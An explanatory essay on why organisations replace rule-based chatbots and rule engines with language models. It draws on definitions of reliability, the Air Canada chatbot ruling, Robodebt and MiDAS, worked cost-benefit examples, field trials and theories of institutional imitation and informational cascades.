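# Why organisations replace reliable rule-based systems with less reliable language models

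## Rule-based software, language models and what reliability means

A rule-based system is software that follows rules or scripts people wrote in advance. Banks, airlines, insurers and government offices have used such systems for decades to answer routine questions and calculate amounts such as premiums and tax bills. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and generates its answer word by word instead of selecting a prewritten one. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, many organisations have used LLMs to answer customers, staff and citizens, and some have replaced rule-based software with them.

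Replacing older software with an LLM looks odd where the software handled its task well, because LLMs sometimes make mistakes that a script did not. Whether that makes an LLM "less reliable" depends on what "reliable" means and on what the older software did, which popular accounts often get wrong.

### One request, four systems

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes the reply, which invited passengers who had "already travelled" to apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply was wrong, and it linked to another page of the same website which said that the airline did not accept applications after travel. Four common kinds of software would handle the question "can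 I claim this discount after I travel?" quite differently.

The simplest rule-based system is a decision tree, a set of menus with a prewritten text at the end of each path. An airline customer might click "Fares", then "Special fares", then "Bereavement", and reach the paragraph on bereavement fares. Everyone who clicks the same buttons sees the same paragraph. If the menus' designers didn't anticipate claims made after travel, a customer with such a claim finds no answer and has to phone the airline. If the paragraph misstates the policy or is out of date, every customer who reaches it gets the wrong answer.

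Many chatbots of the 2010s let customers type instead. They used an intent classifier, usually a small trained model, to sort each message into one of a fixed list of requests ("intents"), each with a scripted reply. Google Cloud's *Intents*, a manual page for its chatbot builder Dialogflow, describes the procedure. A developer supplies example phrases for each intent, machine learning extends them to similar phrases, and a match triggers the developer's reply. When nothing matches, the customer gets a fallback reply such as "I didn't get that. Can you say it again?", one of the stock texts in Google Cloud's *Default intents*.

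This sorting can fail. A question about claiming after travel might be matched to the intent for ordinary refunds, whose scripted reply is true but has nothing to do with bereavement. The scores for two intents can be close. In an example from MSDN Magazine (2018), a classifier built with Microsoft's tools scored a question about savings rates at 0.59 for one intent and 0.44 for another. Classifiers do worse on questions that nobody planned for. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) tested classifiers on 150 intents plus 1,000 questions that fitted none of them. The strongest classifier sorted about 97% of the supported questions correctly, but in the same set-up it recognised only 40% of the unsupported ones. The rest would have received a scripted answer to some other question. No method they tried recognised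 more than 66% of the unsupported questions.

A rule engine computes a decision from encoded rules and a set of facts supplied by a form, an employee or a chatbot. *Rules Engine* (2009), an essay on the software developer Martin Fowler's website, reduces the idea to a bunch of if-then statements, such as one that adds 100 to a car insurance premium if the owner has a mobile phone. The airline's rule might approve the reduced fare if the trip follows a death in the immediate family and the passenger applied before travelling. The answer is wrong if someone enters the wrong date or if the rule departs from the written policy.

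An LLM that answers from retrieved documents works in two stages. A search component looks through the airline's pages and manuals for passages that resemble the question, and the software pastes the best matches into the model's input. The model then writes an answer. It can handle a question like "my gran died, I've already flown, can I get some money back?", which most menus could not. But the search may return the page on ordinary refunds, or last year's policy. Even with the right page in its input, the model can produce a fluent sentence that the page contradicts, and nothing catches the error unless a developer has added a check.

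Nobody can tell from the ruling whether Moffatt used a rule-based chatbot or a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a Canadian law firm's note on the case, raises the possibility that it was rule-based, with an inaccurate or outdated script. The exchange took place almost three weeks before ChatGPT came out, which makes a rule-based chatbot more likely but doesn't prove it, since LLMs already existed. The error may equally have come from a script that nobody checked, although people often cite the case as an example of an LLM making up a policy. The ruling also contains no sign that the chatbot had replaced anything.

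### Four things "reliable" can mean

Coverage is the share of requests a system attempts to answer. Accuracy is the share of attempted answers that are correct. Consistency is how often a system gives the same answer to a repeated request. Ease of correction is how quickly the organisation can fix a wrong answer and be confident that it stays fixed.

A system that does well on one of accuracy, consistency and coverage often does badly on another. A decision tree that returns one of a dozen well-checked paragraphs has excellent accuracy and perfect consistency, but it leaves most customers without an answer. An LLM attempts nearly everything, and whether the wider coverage is worth the additional errors depends on the task. Someone who calls the old system "more reliable" usually means its accuracy or consistency, while a manager who calls it useless is probably thinking of its coverage, and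 both can be right.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have long separated reliability from average performance. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, carry the idea over to AI agents. (An agent is an LLM with tools, so that it can take actions and not only answer.) They measure consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety in the sense of limited damage, and they keep all of these apart from accuracy. Their score for consistent outcomes shows how far the separation goes. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction $p$ of repeated runs, its score on that task is

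$$(2p-1)^2.$$

On this measure of consistency, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A script that repeats a false sentence every time would therefore also score 1. In one paper's words, a less capable system "can be highly reliable within its envelope", which is about the fairest short statement of the case for rule-based software.

It also matters how visible a failure is. *I still care about the code* (2025), an essay about AI programming assistants, assesses risk by combining the impact of an error, its probability and the chance that someone will catch it. The chance of catching an error matters in customer service too. A customer who gets "I didn't get that" can see that the system has failed and tries again or calls, while one who gets a confident wrong answer about a discount books the flight without knowing about the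 error.

A script is the easiest to correct, because an employee only has to edit one paragraph. Rule engines are harder to correct than their reputation suggests, because the result of one rule can trigger another. *Rules Engine* cites frequent accounts that such systems were easy to set up but very hard to maintain, because a small change in one place had unintended consequences elsewhere. An LLM has no single line that contains the answer. The organisation can rewrite the source page or the model's instructions, but it then has to ask the question many times, in many wordings, to check whether the fix worked. With any of these systems, somebody must first notice the error. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but only three months after the conversation and in reply to a complaint.

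### Why an LLM's answer can change

An LLM builds its answer from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the "temperature", a setting that spreads the probabilities more evenly across tokens as it rises. The software then usually draws a token at random according to these probabilities.

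*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) works through a toy refund request with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a clarifying question, or deny the request. With scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 and a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. Roughly one run in three therefore does something other than look up the order, even when the customer's words are identical. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a lookup rises to 87%. At 2, it falls to 45%, and the probability of denial rises to 8%. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so one early difference can change everything after it. This may only change the phrasing in a chat, but it can change what happens to the refund when an agent handles the request.

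Developers can turn off the random draw so that the model always takes the most likely token, a setting called temperature zero, but this does not guarantee identical answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and when two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one is chosen. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small open models without any random draw and varied only the type of chip, the number of chips and how many questions the machine processed at once. Two answers to one question diverged where one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. For one model that writes out long chains of reasoning, accuracy on a set of competition maths problems had a standard deviation of about nine percentage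 points across twelve set-ups. For the two models without such chains, it was under two points. Higher numerical precision removed nearly all of the variation. A two-sentence answer about fares has far fewer points at which a rounding error can change the text.

The same company's chatbot can still vary from one hour to the next on unchanged machines, because providers process many users' requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), summarising work by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that this changing load is the main reason hosted LLMs give different outputs for the same prompt. *CoRun* (2026) describes existing methods that prevent this variation by making each result independent of the batch but reduce throughput, and proposes padding every batch to a fixed size to recover speed.

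It would not help when the input changes, which in practice happens constantly. Someone edits the website and the search returns a different passage. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that the provider may replace the model behind the same product name without announcing it. Customers word the same question differently, and Rabanser and colleagues found that some models handled rewording much worse than others. They also ran each task five times on 15 models released up to mid-2026, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, and found that outcomes were inconsistent across all of them.

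### Why fixed rules can be wrong every time

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, but that output can be wrong. Someone has to translate the written policy into code, and policies are rarely written with programmers in mind. The OECD's *Cracking the code* proposes that governments publish official machine-readable versions of their rules, which computers could then apply consistently. In a summary of the idea, the OECD (2020) notes that without an official version, agencies and businesses each make their own translation, which can introduce errors.

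In Moffatt's case, Air Canada's page excluded requests made after travel "has been completed". Moffatt had bought two one-way tickets, flew out on 12 November, applied on 17 November and was due to fly back on 18 November, so whether the travel was complete depends on whether two one-way tickets make one trip. A programmer who encodes the policy has to decide this, and the engine will then apply that decision to every such passenger, even if it is wrong. An LLM that errs on one such request in twenty harms fewer people, but the complaints look unrelated and are harder to trace to a cause. A miscoded rule does more damage until somebody notices the pattern in its errors, after which one edit may fix it.

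Determinism also doesn't cleanly separate old software from new. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* contrasts LLMs with compilers, the programs that translate source code for a machine. That contrast is sharp, but the one between LLMs and older chatbots is less clear. When Microsoft introduced its own language-understanding service, it described two established ways to interpret a typed request, handcrafted rules and trained models, and judged the trained models more robust. Intent classifiers are trained models, so many older chatbots were already partly statistical. Even their wording could vary, since a Dialogflow chatbot with several versions of a reply picks one at random, according to Google Cloud's *Responses*. Such a chatbot still counts as rule-based because a person wrote every sentence the customer could receive.

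### Three different changes

"They replaced the old system with AI" can describe three quite different events.

An organisation may replace only the interface. An LLM reads the customer's message and phrases the reply, while a rule engine still works out whether a discount applies. This is a hybrid system, in which an LLM handles language while fixed rules make or check the decisions. Its typical errors are misread messages and garbled explanations of correct results.

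Or the LLM may replace the decision itself, so that its output determines whether the passenger gets the money. This is the change people tend to fear, and it gives up the most consistency. It is easy to confuse with a milder practice, in which an LLM helps to write the rules but plays no part in running them. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports such experiments with American benefits policy, and says that humans must review the models' output.

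The remaining possibility is that there was no rule-based system to replace. The organisation adds an LLM where customers previously had web pages to read or staff to call. New York City's chatbot was an addition of this kind. Rabanser and colleagues list it among recent failures because it gave businesses illegal advice. It should be compared with a web page or a telephone queue, so its errors are not evidence that anyone replaced a reliable system with an unreliable one.

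There are five competing explanations for why some organisations have replaced a working rule-based system with an LLM. The LLM may be an upgrade, because it helps enough additional people to outweigh its extra errors. Organisations may be copying one another because they are unsure of the benefits and feel that being different is risky. Executives, managers and engineers may advance their careers by adopting LLMs, whether or not the service improves. Vendors may withdraw the older product, so customers who want to keep it cannot. Or the organisation's borne share, the fraction of the harm from a system's errors that falls on the organisation itself, may be so small that the organisation gives those errors little weight in its decision.

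## The case that replacement is an upgrade

The simplest of the five explanations is that organisations switch because LLMs serve their customers better. People who hold this view can concede that an LLM makes mistakes a script would not, but they argue that a script looks accurate partly because it never attempts the hard questions.

### What scripts leave out

A scripted chatbot can answer only the questions its developers anticipated. Sameer Hasan, technology chief of the American furniture retailer Williams-Sonoma, told the news site VentureBeat that chatbots had historically been "pretty basic", while customers' questions are rarely as simple as asking where an order is.

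The common complaint that scripts also need exact wording applies to menus and keyword matching, but less to intent classifiers. Larson and colleagues found that these classifiers mostly fail on questions that have no script. To cover each new kind of request, somebody has to collect example phrases, write a reply and check that messages meant for older intents don't now match the new one.

Rule engines have the same problem with more money at stake. Michigan's unemployment agency ran its taxes and benefits on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), whose rules did not fully cover the new kinds of claim created by the CARES Act, the 2020 pandemic relief law. In a reply to state auditors, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that it had programmed MiDAS to allow a stop on payments when it received conflicting information about an ordinary claim, but not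 for issues unique to the pandemic claims. By then the agency had chosen a $78 million replacement for its claims technology from the consultancy Deloitte. According to a January statement by the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023), one attraction was that staff could make changes swiftly.

That is a lot of money to spend on keeping up with policy. But Michigan chose the new system in November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and it was buying newer claims software. An organisation whose rules cost too much to maintain has a reason to replace them, but the replacement may well be better-organised rules.

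LLMs also need maintenance, but of a different kind. An employee can often change an LLM's answer by rewriting a source page, without anticipating every phrasing of the question. However, *The "Intern" in the Machine*, an essay by Salesforce, which sells LLM agents, warns buyers that agents need continued monitoring and tuning after launch. It also describes how a fixed rule failed. When Salesforce's own service agent started recommending competitors' software, the company gave it the rule "Never mention another company's product". The agent could then no longer help customers connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Salesforce replaced the rule with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The essay reports that this worked but gives no figures.

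### When wider coverage is worth more errors

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 requests. Its rules attempt 6,000 of them and get 99% of those right, while an LLM would attempt 9,500 and get 92% right.

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 5,940 | 60 | 4,000 |
| LLM | 8,740 | 760 | 500 |

Let a right answer be worth $v$, an unanswered request cost $u$ and a wrong answer cost $w$, counting everyone's gains and losses, whoever bears them. The rules are then worth $5940v - 60w - 4000u$, and the LLM is worth $8740v - 760w - 500u$. The LLM comes out ahead when

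$$2800v + 3500u > 700w, \quad\text{or}\quad w < 4v + 5u.$$

For each extra wrong answer, the LLM gives four more right ones and leaves five fewer people without a reply. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the question is about.

For questions about opening hours, suppose a right answer is worth $1, an unanswered question costs $1 because the customer has to look elsewhere, and a wrong answer costs $6 because the customer wastes a trip. Over the 10,000 requests, the LLM is then worth $2,100 more than the rule-based system, and it stays ahead as long as a wrong answer costs less than $9.

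For questions about entitlement to a benefit, a right answer might be worth $5, and an unanswered question might cost $10 for a phone call and a wait. But a wrong answer might cost $500 on average, because some people who qualify will never apply. The LLM would be the better choice only if a wrong answer cost less than $70, and with these figures the rule-based system is worth about $300,000 more.

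That second verdict assumes that callers can get through. If they can't, and many abandon their claims, an unanswered question might cost $200. The threshold then rises to $1,020, and the LLM becomes the better choice for benefits too. This is probably the best argument for LLMs in public services, since counts of wrong answers leave out the people who give up. Comparing the two systems therefore requires knowing what happens to the people whom the old one turned away, as well as how accurate each system is.

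### The bet on better models

The verdict also changes as models improve. If the LLM's coverage stays at 9,500 but its accuracy rises to 97%, it gives 225 more wrong answers than the rules instead of 700. In the first version of the benefits example, with the phone line working, the threshold rises from $70 to about $228, which is still too low to favour the LLM. At 99% accuracy, the LLM gives only 35 more wrong answers than the rules, the threshold rises to $1,495, and the LLM is clearly the better choice. A manager who expects that improvement during the contract could sensibly buy a system that is worse today.

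Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who start with a script and get more freedom as they prove reliable. Demetri Salvaggio, who runs customer operations at the corporate travel company Engine, told VentureBeat's readers, "Don't take the fast-follower strategy with this technology". He argues that companies that start early build expertise that latecomers can't easily hire.

A company that waits two years can buy the better model then. Waiting only hurts if the expertise takes long to acquire. Engine deployed its first agent in 12 business days, which is some evidence that it doesn't, although it helped that Engine already ran on Salesforce's platform. Learning what customers ask and where the agent goes wrong presumably takes longer than deployment, but a company can learn those things from a pilot. The expectation that models will improve is therefore a decent reason to start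 early, but a much weaker reason to switch off the old system early.

### What happened when companies tried it

There are good field experiments on LLMs in customer contact, but most compare the LLM with unassisted staff or with no service at all, and few compare it with a scripted chatbot.

*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial in customer support. The Chinese online retailer Alibaba randomly gave about half of nearly 6,000 recently hired service workers an LLM assistant for four weeks in early 2024. The assistant suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a next step, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. Access to the assistant cut the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and the length of the chat by 1.1%, and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale. Workers used the suggestions in only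 about a fifth of their chats, and using them raised ratings by an estimated 0.184 points.

After 38% of chats, customers came back with the same problem within three days, and the assistant made no detectable difference to that rate. Customers were somewhat happier, but there is no sign that the company solved more of their problems. Workers who had the best ratings before the trial got worse on both measures, possibly because the assistant disrupted how they handled several chats at once.

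Alibaba did not replace a rule-based system in this trial. Customers still began with a chatbot that chose from a predefined set of actions, and they reached a worker only if the chatbot failed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied technical support for businesses, where human staff also used an LLM. The staff resolved more cases per hour, but according to Ni and colleagues' summary, average satisfaction and resolution rates changed little.

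*Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven randomised experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. Customers dealt directly with the LLM in some of them. A chatbot that answered questions before purchase raised sales by 16.3%, but the control group had no interactive help, so the gain came entirely from added coverage. The gain was about 2–3% where the LLM refined search queries that an older machine-learning system already handled, and there was no detectable gain in advertising. This pattern fits the coverage argument, although the tasks differ, so what the LLM was compared with may not explain the whole gap. Return rates and ratings did not worsen, which is some evidence that the chatbot wasn't just talking people into bad purchases. Two of the researchers consulted for the platform and a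 third worked there.

*Conversational AI Chatbots in FinTech CRM*, by Vignesh, Vadivel and colleagues, directly compares rule-based chatbots with LLM agents across 47 financial technology firms in Asia. It reports that the share of problems solved at first contact rose by 8.4 percentage points after firms introduced rule-based chatbots and by 22.3 points after they introduced LLM agents. The result fits the view that replacement is an upgrade, but it is hard to put much trust in it. The method relies on a comparison group of firms that never introduced a chatbot, yet the paper classifies all 47 firms as having introduced one. A table about handing customers over to staff also has a title about loans and payment stress.

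Companies describe their own results more enthusiastically. Engine told VentureBeat that its agent for cancellations saves about $2 million a year and that customer satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.2 out of 5. There was no control group, and the agent took over employees' work, so again it did not replace a script. Engine said these cancellations follow predictable patterns, which suggests that a decent script might have achieved part of the saving.

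The academic studies all used models from mid-2024 or earlier, so they probably understate what current models can do. They support adding LLMs to customer contact, especially where customers previously got no answer, but provide much less evidence about removing a script that worked.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and the reputation of rules

Defenders of the switch can also question whether rules are as reliable as their reputation suggests. Two of the worst failures of automated government in recent decades involved fixed rules and no LLM.

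From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's government used a system that became known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. The Federal Court of Australia described the method in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the year's fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the agency asked the person to explain the difference, and it demanded repayment if it didn't get a satisfactory explanation.

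A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then stop work and correctly report no income while on benefits in the second half. Averaging would assign A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the student would appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit that the scheme was unlawful, had similarly worked full-time for six months before starting to study.

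The formula gave the same answer every time, but it assumed that people's income was stable over the year, which was nearly always false. An analysis for the Royal Commission into the scheme, republished by the policy site Austaxpolicy, found that among benefit recipients with earnings, income was stable for fewer than 3% of those on youth payments, about 5% of those on the main unemployment payment and 5–10% of those on parenting payments.

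By the court's figures, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. These figures don't give an error rate, because a person may still owe part of a debt that had no proper legal basis. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's later inquiry into six people involved, summarises the Royal Commission's description of the results as "frequently inaccurate".

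That inquiry also shows why a simple formula took so long to fix. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. The inquiry found that one official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was on its way to Cabinet in 2015, and a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Ombudsman concluded that year that the system complied with the law, and the system resumed operation. The formula was technically easy to change, but people kept receiving demands while officials defended it.

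Robodebt took over work in which staff had investigated discrepancies. MiDAS, by contrast, replaced a 30-year-old mainframe computer, according to Open Minds' *Audit Of Michigan Integrated Data Automated System* (2017). One aim was to make the data more accurate. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan let MiDAS identify unemployment fraud and impose penalties, often without any human involvement.

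The fullest count of errors by Michigan's unemployment fraud software is in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of another 22,589 that the computer had flagged and an investigator had then handled. In most of these roughly 44,000 reversals, the person had received too much money but had not intended fraud, so the software was much better at spotting overpayments than at judging intent. The commonly cited error rate of 93%, which the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) repeats, comes from a first, partial review of cases that Michigan Public (2016) covered. Another common figure, 92%, comes from a state audit which found that judges had upheld fraud in only 8% of appeals, and people who appeal are not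 a random sample.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals to averaging wages over a whole quarter, based on an interim count of cases that investigators had also handled. The agency also made errors in the other direction. According to Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site, auditors later found that it had set penalties too low at least 49% of the time, and they blamed incorrect programming of the same software.

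An organisation therefore has to measure its rules' accuracy rather than assume the 99% in the worked example. If only 15% of the rules' answers were right, as with the fraud findings that MiDAS made alone, the LLM in that example would be the better choice however serious a wrong answer was, because it would give more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

But neither case shows that an LLM would have done better at the same job. Officials chose to average incomes, and an LLM told to do the same would have produced much the same debts. Fixed rules also had the advantage that reviewers could trace thousands of wrong findings to a single step in the calculation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended letting independent experts examine the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions. That access is far more useful when the experts are inspecting a formula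 than when they are inspecting a language model.

### Tasks the old system already covered

The upgrade view is weakest where the old software already answered every request. Suppose the rules and the LLM both attempt all 10,000 requests, still at 99% and 92% accuracy. The LLM now gives 700 fewer right answers and 700 more wrong ones, and nobody who previously went without a reply gets one. Replacement is therefore not an upgrade for any values of $v$, $u$ and $w$. Setting a kitchen timer by voice and working out a tax bill from a completed form are roughly this kind of task.

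Even where the script's coverage was poor, that is a reason to add an LLM, but replacing the script needs a further argument. In the original example, the organisation could let the script keep its 6,000 requests and give the LLM only the rest. If the LLM errs equally often on easy and hard questions, this combination gives 9,160 right answers and 340 wrong ones. The LLM alone gives 8,740 right and 760 wrong. Both options leave the same 500 requests unanswered, so keeping the script is better however the organisation weighs right, wrong and missing answers. Alibaba had a similar arrangement, which tried predefined actions first and then turned to staff assisted by an LLM.

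Full replacement may lose little if the LLM's errors fall almost entirely on questions the script never attempted. It also removes the need to sort requests between two systems, which older classifiers did badly because they often failed to recognise questions that had no script. Running one system also costs less than running two. An organisation can measure the LLM's errors before the switch by testing it on the questions the script already handles. One that turned off a working script without this test was either guessing about quality or had some other reason for switching.

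## Imitation between organisations when the benefits are uncertain

An organisation that has not tested an LLM against its script can still look at what other organisations have done and copy them. Sociologists and economists have studied this kind of copying for decades, mostly in cases much older than LLMs. Their theories can be applied to a hypothetical insurer whose scripted chatbot answers some routine policy questions accurately but can't handle the rest. Its managers are deciding whether to replace the script with an LLM but don't know whether customers would benefit.

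### Pressure, legitimacy and fashion

*The iron cage revisited*, by the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell (2000, first published in 1983), gives the best-known account of why organisations in the same field grow alike. It distinguishes coercive, mimetic and normative pressures, which *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities* (Kiene, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) summarises.

Coercive pressure comes from outsiders such as governments or investors. If an insurer's parent company orders all its subsidiaries to use LLMs in customer service, the insurer will comply whatever its managers think. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others that seem successful, so the managers might buy an LLM because a larger rival has one and is growing. Normative pressure comes from the expectations of a profession. The insurer's head of customer service may have learned at conferences and in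 earlier jobs that a modern service department uses LLMs, and would recommend one even if no rival had it.

Better evidence would mainly weaken the mimetic pressure. A trial in which the script beat the LLM would give the managers a reason not to copy their rival, but they would still have to follow the parent company's order. DiMaggio and Powell suggested that vague goals and uncertain technology, among other conditions, affect these pressures, but they did not test their hypotheses in the essay, according to AcaWiki's summary, *The iron cage revisited*.

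Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, had earlier argued that organisations adopt some practices because society regards them as proper, and that this improves their chances of survival even if the practices do not improve their work. Their examples include data processing. Such techniques make an organisation look "appropriate, rational, and modern" and protect it from claims of negligence. The insurer's board might ask why customers still have to click through menus, and buying an LLM would address that concern whether or not customers got better answers.

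Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to leave a gap between their official structure and their daily work, which sociologists call decoupling. An insurer could announce an AI assistant while its staff kept using the old rules to settle coverage questions. A press release about a replacement is therefore weak evidence that the organisation has stopped using the old system.

*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) defines a fashion as a passing collective belief that a technique is at the forefront of progress. Consultants, business media, management gurus and business schools compete to spread such beliefs. To become fashionable, a technique has to look both efficient and new, so the insurer's script is at a disadvantage however accurate it is.

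Abrahamson's main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting in which workers discuss how to improve their product. He cites an estimate that 90% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80% of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. A company can easily cancel a meeting, but going back to the script will cost the insurer more if it has let the script go out of date and the people who maintained it have left.

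Abrahamson thinks managers adopt fashionable techniques partly to deal with real problems, and that a fashion can help them learn. In an earlier paper, *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), he argued that the processes that spread inefficient innovations may operate alongside those that spread efficient ones. The insurer therefore can't decide whether to buy an LLM just from knowing that LLMs are fashionable.

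The fact that many insurers have bought language models does not prove that they copied each other. *Isomorphism, diffusion and decoupling*, a review of this literature, criticises researchers for treating similarity between organisations as a cause of spreading practices, when it is a possible result. Similarity can also have other causes. Kiene and colleagues describe a rival school, organisational ecology, in which organisations resemble each other partly because the ones that were different failed. ChatGPT's release also gave every insurer the same new option, so many might have bought language models around the same time without watching anyone else.

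### How careful buyers can all choose wrongly

Copying can lead to bad decisions even if nobody cares about fashion or legitimacy. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. Each person sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had. An informational cascade starts when it makes sense for people to follow the earlier choices whatever their own evidence suggests.

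Suppose similar insurers decide one after another whether to replace the script with the LLM. The LLM is either better for all of them or worse for all of them, and they initially consider the two equally likely. Each insurer makes a private evaluation that points to the right choice two times in three. An insurer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Now suppose the LLM is worse.

The first insurer has only its own evaluation to go on, so it buys the LLM with probability 1/3. The second can infer the first one's evaluation from its choice. If the first bought, the second also buys when its own evaluation favours the LLM, which happens with probability 1/3. With probability 2/3 its evaluation favours the script. The two evaluations then cancel out, and it buys on the toss of a coin. Given that the first insurer bought, the second therefore buys with probability

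$$\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac12=\frac23,$$

and the chance that both buy is 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. The same steps give the other entries in the table.

| First two insurers | If the LLM is worse | If the LLM is better |
|---|---|---|
| Both buy | 2/9 | 5/9 |
| One buys | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Neither buys | 5/9 | 2/9 |

If the third insurer sees two purchases, the odds in the table are 5 to 2 that the LLM is better. If its own evaluation favours the script, those odds halve to 5 to 4, which still leaves a 56% chance that the LLM is better, so it buys the LLM despite its evaluation. The fourth insurer knows that the third would have bought whatever its evaluation showed, so it learns nothing from that purchase and faces the same odds of 5 to 2. It also buys, as does every insurer after it, so a hundred purchases provide no more information than the first two.

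If the first two insurers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. The probability that the line eventually settles on the wrong choice is therefore

$$\frac29+\left(\frac29\right)^2+\left(\frac29\right)^3+\dots=\frac{2/9}{1-2/9}=\frac27.$$

This agrees with the general formula in the 1992 paper. If each evaluation is right with probability $p$, the chance of settling on the right choice is

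$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)},$$

which is 5/7 when $p$ is 2/3. Cascades also start quickly. The chance that none has started after ten insurers is $(2/9)^5$, or about 1 in 1,850.

Following others is sensible for each insurer because it reduces the chance of error from about 33%, if the insurer relied only on its own evaluation, to 29%. But a hundred insurers that pooled their evaluations would almost certainly find the right answer. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research that followed, shows that seeing only others' choices provides less than half of the gain in accuracy possible from seeing everyone's evidence. When evaluations are right two times in three, the survey's formula gives a share of one-seventh.

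A respected leader can make the industry slightly more likely to choose wrongly. If the first insurer's evaluation is known to be a little more accurate than the rest, the second insurer follows it instead of tossing a coin, and so does everyone else. The whole industry then depends on one evaluation and makes the wrong choice nearly one time in three.

### Trials, published results and second thoughts

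Some of these assumptions fit AI purchasing well. Buyers decide at different times, and they know more about each other's purchases than about the results, because vendors can advertise their customers' names without publishing error rates.

The assumption that each insurer has only weak evidence is less realistic, because an insurer can test both systems on the same questions before it decides. If these trials identified the right choice 95% of the time, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 29% to under 3%. But trials cost money, while watching rivals is nearly free. Bikhchandani and colleagues note in their survey that people are more likely to follow others when they have to pay for their own evidence.

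Publishing results helps even more, because one published trial can undo the influence of a hundred purchases. Suppose a hundred insurers have bought the LLM in a cascade, and somebody then publishes an unfavourable trial that is as reliable as a single insurer's evaluation. The odds that the LLM is better fall from 5:2 to 5:4. If the next insurer's own evaluation is also unfavourable, the odds fall to 5:8 and it declines. In the 1992 paper's calculations for evaluations that are right 75% of the time, the chance of being in the right cascade after 1,000 decisions rose from 81% with no published evidence to 86% with one release on average, and to 98% with ten.

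Buyers can also change their minds after using a product. The 1992 paper describes growers in a New Mexico village who adopted a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. Adoption rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% by 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse. An insurer might similarly discover that its LLM handles more conversations but gives answers that staff later have to correct. This is harder to notice than the taste of corn, because somebody has to check the answers.

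Insurers also have more options than buying or declining. An insurer can run a pilot or keep the script for some questions, and others would learn more from its decision if they could see how fully it had adopted the language model. Insurers' scripts may also differ in quality, and an insurer whose script covers 90% of questions learns little from a purchase by one whose script covers 30%.

Mistakes are also more likely than in the model if the insurers' evaluations are not independent. Several insurers might rely on the same vendor's demonstration or hire the same consultant, so two purchases could rest on a single misleading piece of evidence. The model probably fits quick purchases made soon after ChatGPT came out better than later ones by companies with their own trial results.

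### Whether firms follow their peers into AI

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that changed what firms believed about each other. *Innovation without Borders?* (Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 3,300 firms in 12 European Union countries. The researchers asked each firm what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. Most firms guessed too low. The researchers then gave a random half of the sample the true figures.

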